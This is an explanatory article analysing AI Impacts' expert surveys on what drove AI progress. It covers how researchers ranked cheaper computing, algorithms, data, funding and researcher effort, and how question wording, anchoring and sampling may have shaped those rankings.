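# What AI researchers believe drove AI progress: cheaper computing, better algorithms and researcher effort

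## What are the inputs to AI progress, and how do they depend on one another?

AI progress is the growth in what AI systems can do, from sorting photographs in the early 2010s to writing software and proving theorems now. Researchers and economists usually explain it by its inputs: the people who do the research, the computing they use, the data the systems learn from, the methods, and the money that funds them all. They have not settled how much each input contributed. One source of evidence is the opinion of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of the technology, has gathered those opinions since 2016 through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

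### The five inputs

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey round, lists five inputs to AI progress: researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, effort to make training datasets larger and more available, funding, and progress in AI algorithms.

Researcher effort is human research labour. Ideally, analysts would measure it in researchers of constant quality, because a laboratory that doubles its staff by hiring beginners does not double its research. In practice, they use headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses staff growth at the leading AI companies as his measure.

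The cost of computing is the price of a fixed amount of arithmetic. AI systems learn and run by adding and multiplying enormous quantities of numbers, and engineers count each addition or multiplication as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers use "compute" to mean the number of these operations a piece of work takes. NVIDIA's H100, for some years the standard chip for training AI, cost about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI. A dollar spent on such chips buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year.

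Work on training datasets covers gathering, cleaning and labelling the text, images and other material a system learns from, and now generating some of it artificially. Funding is money from any source, such as revenue, investors or government grants.

Algorithms are the methods used to develop a model, including its design and training procedure. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less training compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both effects.

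These inputs overlap. Tadepalli counts the removal of duplicated text from web data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up, which treats it as an algorithmic improvement, but a survey respondent could just as well count it as an improvement in datasets. Gains from chips are also hard to separate from gains from algorithms. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, specialised features such as support for less precise number formats made AI chips up to ten times better value, on top of the general trend. But faster calculation in these formats is useful only once somebody has worked out how to train a model with them.

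### Cheaper computing, more spending and more compute

People who credit AI progress to "compute" may mean that computing got cheaper, that companies spent more on it, or that the total number of operations went up. Total compute is spending multiplied by the number of operations per dollar.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on computing at $1 a unit, which buys one million units. Some years later the price has fallen to 25 cents and the laboratory spends $10 million, which buys 40 million units. Of that 40-fold rise, the lower price accounts for a factor of 4 and the larger budget for a factor of 10. A survey question about the falling cost of computing is about the 4-fold change, but a respondent who has watched training runs grow 40-fold may well be thinking of the larger number.

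The real figures differ even more. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Over a similar period, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

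Chips have become more expensive, but computing has become cheaper. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Rental prices can also rise temporarily, even though the long-term trend is downward. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that in early 2026 customers had taken all the on-demand capacity for AI chips despite price rises. That September, the cloud company Nebius announced price increases of 17% to 21% on four NVIDIA chip models (Scott 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

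*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The decline comes from better chips, better algorithms and market forces such as competition between sellers. Hardware alone improves several times more slowly, so the figure does not measure the cost of computing.

### How the inputs feed one another

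Funding pays for researchers and compute, and compute costs more at the AI companies with published accounts. In the first three quarters of 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. Its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

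Researchers use compute to produce algorithms. They have to test a new training method, often at several scales, before a company will commit to using it in a large training run, and every test requires chips. This experimental compute is easy to overlook because only the final run produces a named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and about 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the other work's share of operations would be smaller than its share of spending.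 But even if the other work at OpenAI used its chips only half as efficiently as the final runs did, it would still account for more than four-fifths of the operations.

Algorithms and training compute together produce capability. Pilz and colleagues write the last two steps as a pair of functions:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is investment in dollars, f_h the price performance of hardware, b the compute budget in operations, f_a the efficiency of algorithms and p the performance of the finished model. Investment buys operations at a rate set by f_h, and f_a affects how much performance those operations produce. Researchers and datasets have no symbols of their own. Researchers affect performance through f_a, which their work improves, and data is included only as a condition that there be enough of it.

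Compute is also needed after training to run the finished model, which is called inference. Inference earns the revenue that funds the next round of training. Using more compute on each question can also extend a model's abilities, because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts.

Some effects run the other way along the chain. Cheaper computing tempts companies to use so much more of it that their total bill goes up, a pattern that economists call the Jevons paradox and that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) finds in the present market. Heavy spending in turn pushes prices up. In GATE each further unit of compute costs more as worldwide investment grows, because the semiconductor supply chain cannot expand overnight. Money spent on research, on the other hand, brings the price down later. GATE has one law for hardware efficiency and another of the same form for software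 efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. More research spending speeds up improvement. If φ is above zero, improvement slows as S rises, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

The five inputs therefore depend on one another. Funding affects nearly all the others, including the fall in the cost of computing. Progress in algorithms comes largely from researchers using compute that funding bought. If one person credits funding with half of AI progress and another credits researchers with half, they need not disagree, because the funding may have contributed by paying the researchers.

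### Logarithmic scales and effective compute

Quantities that grow 40-fold or 10,000-fold are awkward to show on an ordinary scale, where equal distances represent equal additions. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude. This scale suits AI because performance tends to improve fairly regularly each time compute multiplies. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws".

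Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide up credit for growth. In the laboratory example, the 10-fold rise in spending is 1.0 order of magnitude, the 4-fold fall in price is 0.6, and the 40-fold rise in compute is their sum, 1.6. By this convention, spending supplied about 62% of the growth and cheaper computing about 38%. But if prices had not changed, the laboratory would have had 10 million units of compute instead of 40 million, a loss of far more than 38% of the increase.

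Effective compute extends the same accounting to algorithms by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same score with half the operations, each operation counts double. GATE expresses hardware efficiency, H, as operations a year per dollar and software efficiency, S, as effective operations per physical operation. A unit of effective compute therefore costs 1/(H × S), and doubling either one halves the price. But better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only with new purchases.

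*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4 as an example. Training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold, from about 1.9 × 10²¹ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms for the main phase of training became about three times as efficient each year, or about 80 times (3⁴) over four years. Multiplying the two gains gives a roughly 800,000-fold increase in effective compute. Physical compute contributed 4 orders of magnitude and algorithms 1.9, so algorithms account for about a third of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

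The one-third share attributed to algorithms depends on what is counted. When the improvements that developers make after the main phase of training are included, the paper puts the growth in effective compute closer to ten million-fold, or 7 orders of magnitude. Of these, 3 come from something other than physical compute, so the share of algorithms rises from 32% to 43%. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) raises a related worry that an observed rate of efficiency gain combines the effects of hardware, software, number precision and model design, and that without a fixed reference point, a new definition of compute can hide engineering gains. Epoch AI acknowledges two further simplifications in GATE. The model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, although some methods help large training runs more than small ones, and it leaves out the availability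 and quality of data.

### Why forecasts depend on the division

The laboratory in the example would still end up with 10 times its original compute if chips stopped getting cheaper, and with 4 times if its budget froze while prices kept falling. In either case it would have less compute for experiments than it had planned, so its algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. A spending freeze is plausible because compute cannot keep growing at recent rates without exponentially more capital, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

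If AI takes over research work, the compute that runs AI models also supplies the researcher effort. People who believe that hardware drove past progress will expect a fixed stock of chips to hold such a system back, while those who credit research labour will expect progress to speed up. Tadepalli models this case with the number of chips and the number of human researchers both fixed. Progress then accelerates on its own only if AI is quick enough both in taking over research tasks and in getting more research out of each unit of compute. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he declines to call that share a probability, and his model leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of compute. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for his five other quantities together.

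## What were researchers asked, and how did they rank the inputs?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to imagine that one input to AI progress had been about half as large, and to estimate how much less progress they would have seen. The ranking comes from comparing the typical answers to separate questions about each input, because respondents weren't asked to rank them. The falling cost of computing came first in all three surveys, though it tied with progress in algorithms in 2016. Researcher effort came at or near the bottom each time. Respondents disagreed widely about every input, so the order in between is much less certain.

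### The survey rounds

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016 with three collaborators. They surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and AI Impacts counts 352 respondents. They reported the answers about what drove AI progress in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

The second round ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team listed everyone who had published at the same two conferences in 2021 and gave a random half of the names to another group's survey. They contacted about 4,271 people from the remaining half and received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, a 17% response rate. Anyone who had taken part in 2016 got the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could see whether they had changed their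 minds.

For the third round, in October 2023, the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. About 95% of them finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

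A fourth round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts says it was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own count for 2023 is higher. The results below on what caused AI progress come from the first three rounds.

### Who replied

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, but the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues compared 369 researchers who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list.

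Grace and colleagues then checked whether people with such characteristics had different beliefs about when machines will outperform people at every task and how well that will turn out, and found that mostly they did not. They report no such check for the questions on causes. Researchers in companies might well answer those questions differently, since the largest training runs happen in companies, and it is hard to guess which way their absence moved the results.

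In 2023, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same forecasts as researchers from the four added venues. Those forecasts were about when future milestones would be reached, so this comparison also gives only indirect evidence that the groups asked about the causes of progress in 2022 and 2023 held similar views.

### Who saw the questions on causes

Only some participants saw these questions. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three blocks for the fourth of the questionnaire's seven parts. One block asked about the causes of AI progress, another about progress in the respondent's own research area, and the third about disagreements over the future of AI.

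In 2016, each respondent assigned to the block on causes answered three of its five questions, chosen at random. The five questions received 333 answers in total, which implies that 111 people answered them. That is a little under a third of the 352 respondents, as expected from a three-way split.

Each person answered three of the five questions, so any particular pair of questions reached only three in ten people. In the 2016 survey, only about 33 people would have given an estimate for both computing costs and algorithms. The ranking therefore mostly compares answers about different inputs from partly different groups of people.

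Participants also answered quickly. AI Impacts expected the whole survey to take 12 minutes in 2016 and 15 minutes in 2022, or about two minutes for each part. It warned participants that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked only for their current best guesses. In 2016 it invited about a tenth of participants to comment on how they had interpreted the questions on causes, and another tenth to list the considerations behind their answers.

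### The five questions

The block opens with a warning that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept. AI Impacts asked people to think of progress however they naturally would, and to give approximate answers. Two respondents who agreed about what happened and why could give different percentages if one was thinking of benchmark scores and the other of the distance to human-level AI. At the end of every question, AI Impacts asked how much less progress the respondent would have expected, and left space for a number followed by "% less". It printed one or two example answers with each question.

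For researcher effort, respondents imagined that only half as much had gone into AI research over the past decade, with 500 researchers instead of 1,000, for example. AI Impacts specified that the 500 would be of the same quality. Otherwise, a respondent could have assumed that the field lost only the weaker half of its researchers and that progress would hardly have slowed.

The question on computing starts from a 20-fold fall in the cost of computing hardware and asks respondents to imagine a 5-fold fall instead. A given amount of computing would then cost four times what it really did by the end of the period. AI Impacts describes the smaller fall as around half as far on a logarithmic scale. The exact figure is 54%, because a 5-fold fall is 0.70 orders of magnitude and a 20-fold fall is 1.30.

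The stated length of that period changed between rounds. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the fall takes place over the last 10 years. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts wrote "the last n years" without defining n. Grace and colleagues used "n years" again in 2023, explaining that they did so to match previous surveys, but it matches only the 2022 survey.

If the price of computing falls 20-fold over ten years, a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year. The same fall takes about seven and a half years at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. A respondent who tried to work out n from hardware trends could therefore have judged a different period of AI history from the decade in the other four questions. Many people probably assumed ten years, or ignored the period and thought about the two price falls.

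For the question on data, AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that half as much effort had gone into making training datasets larger and more available. Respondents could picture either half as many datasets or existing datasets that were substantially smaller or lower in quality. AI Impacts did not specify how much smaller or worse those datasets would be.

The funding question covered both academic and industry laboratories. If the average laboratory's budget was $20 million a year, respondents were to suppose that it had been $10 million. They had to decide for themselves whether the missing money would have meant fewer staff, fewer chips or both.

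Finally, respondents imagined half as much progress in AI algorithms over the decade. AI Impacts suggested picturing conceptual insights arriving half as often. Here respondents had to take the slowdown as given, whatever its cause.

### The answers

The table shows the median answers for 2016 and 2022. For 2023, it shows the rank Grace and colleagues gave each input in their preprint. A higher percentage means respondents thought more progress would have been lost.

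| Input made about half as large | 2016 median (number of answers) | 2022 median | 2023 position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% (64) | 60% | Greatest effect |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% | Least effect, with researcher effort |
| Effort on training datasets | 40% (71) | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 40% (68) | 35% | In between |
| Researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% | Least effect, with algorithms |

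The amount of published detail varies by year. For 2016, AI Impacts gives the number of answers, the medians and a histogram for each question. For 2022, it gives medians on its results page, but not the number of answers, means or quartiles. For 2023, Grace and colleagues plotted the means, medians and quartiles on a scale from 0 to 100 without printing the values. They have posted the anonymised responses, so readers can calculate the exact figures.

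The 2022 median of 25% for researcher effort means that at least half of respondents thought halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by 25% or less. The 60% for computing means that at least half thought a 5-fold fall in prices, instead of a 20-fold one, would have reduced progress by 60% or more. Respondents estimated the effect of each input separately, so the five medians are not shares of the credit and add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022.

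In 2022 the typical respondent thought that halving progress in algorithms would have reduced AI progress by half, but that halving the number of researchers would have reduced it by only a quarter. This seems odd, because researchers develop the algorithms. Both answers could be right if half as many researchers would have made well over half as many discoveries. Several people sometimes have the same idea at about the same time, and a smaller field might have dropped its less promising projects first. Or respondents may have answered each question without comparing the two, and in 2016 most of them did not see both.

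### Did the order hold?

Computing costs ranked first in all three years. Researcher effort had the lowest median in 2016 and 2022, and in 2023 it was one of the two inputs that mattered least when halved. Funding and datasets never ranked first or last, though datasets rose to tie for second in 2022.

The ranking of algorithms changed the most. They tied for first in 2016, tied for second in 2022 and were among the bottom two in 2023. The last change is the hardest to explain, because the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds were only about 14 months apart and covered decades that overlapped by almost nine years.

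The ranking method may account for part of it. The 2016 and 2022 rankings come from medians. Grace and colleagues do not say whether they ranked the 2023 inputs by median or mean, and their chart shows both. Answers of 0% and 100% affect a mean much more than a median, and Grace and colleagues found suspiciously many of each. They excluded none of the 2023 answers on causes, so these answers remain in the averages.

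Another possible explanation is that the 2023 survey reached researchers from a wider range of specialties, who may think differently about algorithms. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, and researchers who saw a familiar type of model become much more capable might have started to credit scale more and new ideas less. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

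The 2016 and 2022 results are also hard to compare because the surveys covered different decades. The "past decade" ran from about 2006 to 2016 in the first survey and from 2012 to 2022 in the second, an overlap of only four years. The medians for computing and datasets each rose by 10 points, while those for researcher effort and funding each fell by 5. Researchers may have changed their minds about what drives AI, or they may have judged that cheap computing and large datasets mattered more in the later decade.

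### How large are the gaps?

The highest and lowest medians were 20 points apart in 2016 and 35 points apart in 2022. Inputs ranked next to each other differed by at most 10 points, except in 2022, when funding was 15 points below algorithms and datasets. All the medians are multiples of five, which suggests that people answered in round numbers. If so, a few people writing 50 instead of 40 could shift a median by 10 points.

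A rough calculation shows which gaps could be chance. The standard error of a median is about

1.25 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is their number. AI Impacts does not give s, but 30 points is a plausible figure for percentages that range over the whole scale. With about 67 answers to each question in 2016, the standard error is then 4.6 points. If the two groups of respondents were separate, the difference between two medians would have a standard error of 6.5 points and a 95% margin of about 13 points either way.

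By that standard, the 20-point gap between researcher effort and the two leading inputs in 2016 is probably real, but the 10-point gaps are too small to rely on. The survey therefore cannot show whether its respondents as a group ranked datasets and funding above researcher effort, or algorithms above datasets.

The 2022 survey was about twice as large. If AI Impacts assigned the questions as it had in 2016, each one reached nearly 150 people, and the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Researcher effort then trails computing by 35 points and algorithms by 25, both far larger than that margin. Computing's 10-point lead over algorithms and datasets is borderline.

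A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but it doesn't reduce disagreement between individuals. Grace and colleagues make this point about their forecasts, saying the average was more certain in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more. They also report a wide range of views about how much each input contributed to progress, which they take as a sign of great uncertainty. Even where one input's median is clearly higher than another's, many respondents would rank the two in the opposite order.

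The ranking supports the conclusion that AI researchers as a group thought a smaller fall in computing prices would have reduced progress more than a smaller research workforce would have. It is a much less reliable guide to what any particular researcher thinks. If respondents hold very different views about the same decade, many of them must be some way from the truth.

### The preprint and the journal version

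Grace and colleagues have published the 2023 results twice, and they drew a broader conclusion the first time, in a preprint of January 2024. The preprint's main text has a separate section on the causes of AI progress. They report that respondents expected the greatest loss of progress from halving the fall in computing costs and the least from halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms, but saw all five inputs as having contributed substantially. They write that the fairly even spread of answers "cuts against a common narrative" that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

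In 2022, the latest year with published medians, computing led the other inputs by only 10 points. The typical respondent thought that halving the progress in algorithms or the work on datasets would have slowed AI nearly as much as halving the progress in computing. This small lead suggests that researchers did not generally believe that cheap computing explained most of AI progress and that the other inputs were secondary.

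But given how widely researchers disagreed, the even averages could hide many who have a clear favourite. If a third of respondents gave 100% to computing, a third to algorithms and a third to data, each input would average 33%. Real opinion is surely less extreme. Careless or confused answers would also bring the averages closer together.

The answers are even weaker evidence about compute as a whole, since the question covers only its price, not the growth in spending. A researcher who credits AI progress mainly to ever larger training runs could give a moderate figure for cheaper hardware and a high one for funding. Those answers would look balanced on the chart but would be consistent with the view that compute was the main driver.

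The journal version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 and combines the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues moved the causes of progress to an appendix, with one chart for 2023 and none of the 2022 medians. They left out the remark about a common narrative. In the chart's caption, they added an explanation of how the computing question differed from the others. They still put the fall in computing costs first there, but no longer identified researcher effort and algorithms as the inputs with the least effect. They kept the statement that all the inputs contributed substantially, the wide range of views, and the warning that some respondents may have misunderstood the questions.

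The authors give no reason for these changes. They may have moved the chart to save space, since they put much other material in appendices too. But cutting one sentence and half of another saved almost no space, and both versions use the same 2,778 responses. The authors or their reviewers may have decided that the data were too noisy to support those claims, but that is a guess.

The cuts matter most for the ranking of algorithms. Researcher effort also had the lowest median in 2016 and 2022, so its low rank does not depend on the preprint. The evidence that researchers attach little importance to algorithms is much weaker. It consists of one clause in the caption of the 2023 chart, which the authors later removed, and it conflicts with both earlier surveys. In those, the typical respondent thought that halving progress in algorithms would have halved overall AI progress.

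## How far did the wording shape the answers?

AI Impacts included example answers in every question about the causes of AI progress. The highest example, 75%, was in the question about computing costs, which also got the highest answers. People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just seen. A typical effect of this kind could explain computing's 10-point lead over algorithms and datasets in 2022, but not its 35-point lead over researcher effort. The survey reports include no test of this, so it is unknown how much the examples affected the answers.

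### The example answers

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents to write 50 for researcher effort if they thought progress was linear in the number of researchers, and 20 if they thought only 20% less progress would have been made. For computing costs, the examples were 75 if they thought progress was linear in 1/cost, and again 20. The questions on datasets, funding and algorithms had only one example, 20. AI Impacts had used the same numbers in 2016.

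The 75% comes from the figures in the question. If the price of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a dollar buys 5/20 as much computing, or 75% less. The researcher example is lower because that question removes only half of the researchers.

The phrase "around half as far on a log scale" in the computing question could also lead respondents who think about progress in orders of magnitude to a third answer, roughly 50%. The median answer was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022, with the 2022 figure falling between 50% and the higher example.

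AI Impacts had a good reason to include examples. People asked "how much less" progress there would have been can easily give the percentage that would remain by mistake, and an example shows them that the answer should be the percentage lost.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even one that is obviously irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

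Expertise only partly protects against anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect and value a house, and varied the listing price in the agents' information packs. Agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman put the effect at 41% of the difference between the listing prices, compared with 48% for business students, and noted that the agents denied any influence. A listing price carries some information about a house, so it was sensible for the agents to take some notice of it. AI researchers could likewise have read the 75 as a clue to what the survey team considered reasonable.

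A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues is closer to the survey because it used examples. They asked college graduates to estimate the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Some participants first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others did. Grace and colleagues cite this result as a warning about their own survey, but suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace adds that she knows of only one study that has found the effect, which she calls extreme and surprising. Karger's team also changed the answer format to "1 in X" for the people who saw examples, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

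### How big an effect would matter?

In the wheel experiment, the two numbers were 55 points apart and the two median estimates were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over to the estimates. That ratio is a rough guide to how much the survey's examples could have shifted the answers.

The examples averaged 47.5 for computing, 35 for researcher effort and 20 for the other three inputs. If 36% of the differences between those averages carried over to the answers, the examples would have raised the answers for computing by 10 points relative to algorithms and datasets, and by 4.5 points relative to researcher effort. If respondents noticed only the highest example in each question, the increases would have been 20 and 9 points.

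By either method, anchoring could have produced all of computing's 2022 lead over algorithms and datasets, but at most about a quarter of its lead over researcher effort. The true effect may well be smaller, because Tversky and Kahneman made people compare their answer with the anchor, whereas a survey respondent can skip an example. Every question also included the 20, which would have pulled all five answers down.

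### Evidence against simple anchoring

The examples predict the order of the inputs poorly. Researcher effort had the second-highest example but the lowest median in both 2016 and 2022. Datasets, algorithms and funding all had an example of 20, yet in 2022 the median for funding was 15 points below those for the other two. In 2016, algorithms tied with computing, even though computing's example was 75. Respondents were clearly reacting to the inputs themselves as well as to the examples.

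Some medians also rose and others fell between 2016 and 2022, while the examples stayed the same. This is weaker evidence because most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

But examples can influence answers without pulling them towards the examples' average. AI Impacts tied the 50 for researcher effort to the belief that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Many respondents may have thought this too simple, since researchers duplicate each other's work, and chosen a lower number. The 50 would then have acted as a ceiling, with the 20 as a convenient alternative. The computing question had a higher ceiling, at 75, and the other three questions had none. If respondents used the examples this way, the wording lowered the answers for researcher effort and widened the gap that simple anchoring cannot explain. This is speculation, but the possibility means that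 the low rank of researcher effort does not prove the examples were harmless.

### How to test it

AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone can run a first test of whether the examples in the questions drew answers towards their numbers. If they did, 75 should be much more common among the answers on computing than among those on datasets, funding and algorithms, and 50 should be unusually common among the answers on researcher effort. The effect of 20 is harder to check because it appeared in all five questions. An analyst could only compare how often people answered 20 with how often they gave nearby round numbers such as 15, 25 and 30.

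Clusters at these numbers would not show whether the examples influenced the answers. People like round numbers, and 50 is popular in almost any survey. A respondent who thinks that progress is proportional to the computing a dollar buys should answer 75, with or without an example. The absence of a cluster would be more informative, though an example can also shift answers even if nobody copies it.

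The reports on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys do not include this analysis. The most detailed reanalysis of the data, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), deals with the forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. He has released his code and the source data, which should make further checks easier.

A better test would be to ask the questions again, giving a random half of respondents the current examples and the other half different ones or none. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 30 points, 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in means. A survey of this size could easily include that many people. In 2023, AI Impacts sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of its 2,778 respondents, and 10%, or about 278 people, would be nearly enough for both groups.

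The team has already run one experiment of this kind on another topic. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an additional example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. However, that example was a description, and respondents chose from five options ranging from "much less" to "much more". A numerical example could influence answers more when people have to write in their own number.

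### The 0% and 100% answers

Grace and colleagues found a surprising number of 0% and 100% answers for all five inputs, and took this as a sign that some respondents may have misunderstood the questions. An answer of 0% means that halving the input would have made no difference, and 100% means that it would have wiped out the decade's progress.

Some of these answers could be sincere. A researcher who thinks that chips alone determined the speed of progress might write 0 for researcher effort, and one who thinks that modern AI would never have taken off with more expensive chips might write 100 for computing. A sincere answer of 100 for funding is harder to explain, because laboratories would still have had half their budgets.

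The most likely mistake is giving the percentage of progress that would still have happened instead of the percentage that would have been lost. Someone who expected no loss might write 100 instead of 0. If so, the problem extends beyond the 0s and 100s, because someone who meant 20% less progress and made the same mistake would have written 80, which looks like any other answer.

The timing questions give some idea of how often respondents get confused. Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of an event within each of several periods, and that chance cannot fall as the period gets longer. About 200 of 2,752 respondents (7%) gave at least one set of answers in which it did, and the team removed those answers. The team had no similar way to identify mistakes in the answers about the causes of progress, because any number from 0 to 100 is logically possible.

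The effect on the averages depends on how the mistaken answers are split. Suppose that people who understood the questions would give an average of 60% for computing and 25% for researcher effort, but that 20% of respondents misunderstand, half of them writing 0 and half 100. The means become

computing: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

researcher effort: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30

The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 28. The medians don't change, because the extra answers are split equally between the two ends.

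If all the mistaken answers are at one end, the median moves too. If the 20% all wrote 0 for computing, the mean would drop from 60 to 48. The median would fall by about 10 points, assuming the same spread of answers as before.

Mistakes that people made on every question could help explain why the answers looked so even in 2023. But they are a poor explanation for the large gap between computing and researcher effort, because that gap would probably have been wider without them.

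### How much wording mattered elsewhere in the survey

AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording on its forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task. They asked the other half for the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two groups should have produced the same forecast, but the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

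The team calculated those dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers, but the difference is just as clear in the raw numbers. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent in the first group put the 50% chance at 20 years. In the second group, the median chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. In effect, experts gave the same event a 50% or 30% chance, depending on which way round the question was asked.

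A 20-point effect on the causes questions would be twice computing's 2022 lead over algorithms and datasets, and more than half of its lead over researcher effort. But the forecasts are an imperfect guide, because they concern the future and respondents may have firmer views about a decade they worked through.

The answers differ even more when AI Impacts asks about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot explain this gap of about 70 years. The wording may not be the only cause, because they first asked the jobs group about four specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

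Other changes in wording made little difference. In 2023, three versions of a question on the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment had median answers of 5%, 10% and 5%. It is therefore hard to predict how much a change in wording will affect the answers to a given question.

Each question on the causes of progress came in only one version, although AI Impacts lists the use of several wordings as one of the survey's strengths in its *FAQ*. AI Impacts also says there that it asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, which can reveal that somebody has misread a question. It is much less likely to reveal anchoring, given that the estate agents did not notice their own.

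### Who answered, and whether it could tilt views on compute

In 2023, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters here only if they and academics hold different views on compute. Industry researchers see what happens when a company trains a model on ten times as many chips, which could lead them to give computing more credit. They also see unpublished methods and data work that academics do not, which could lead them to give it less. Academics may rate computing highly because they have so little of it.

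Even a large disagreement between industry and academic researchers would have changed the averages only slightly. Grace and colleagues do not report what share of non-respondents worked in industry, but if it was 30%, industry researchers would make up about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone contacted. If they rated the effect of computing costs 20 points higher than academics did, their underrepresentation would have lowered the average by only 2 points. If half of non-respondents worked in industry, the average would be a little over 3 points too low.

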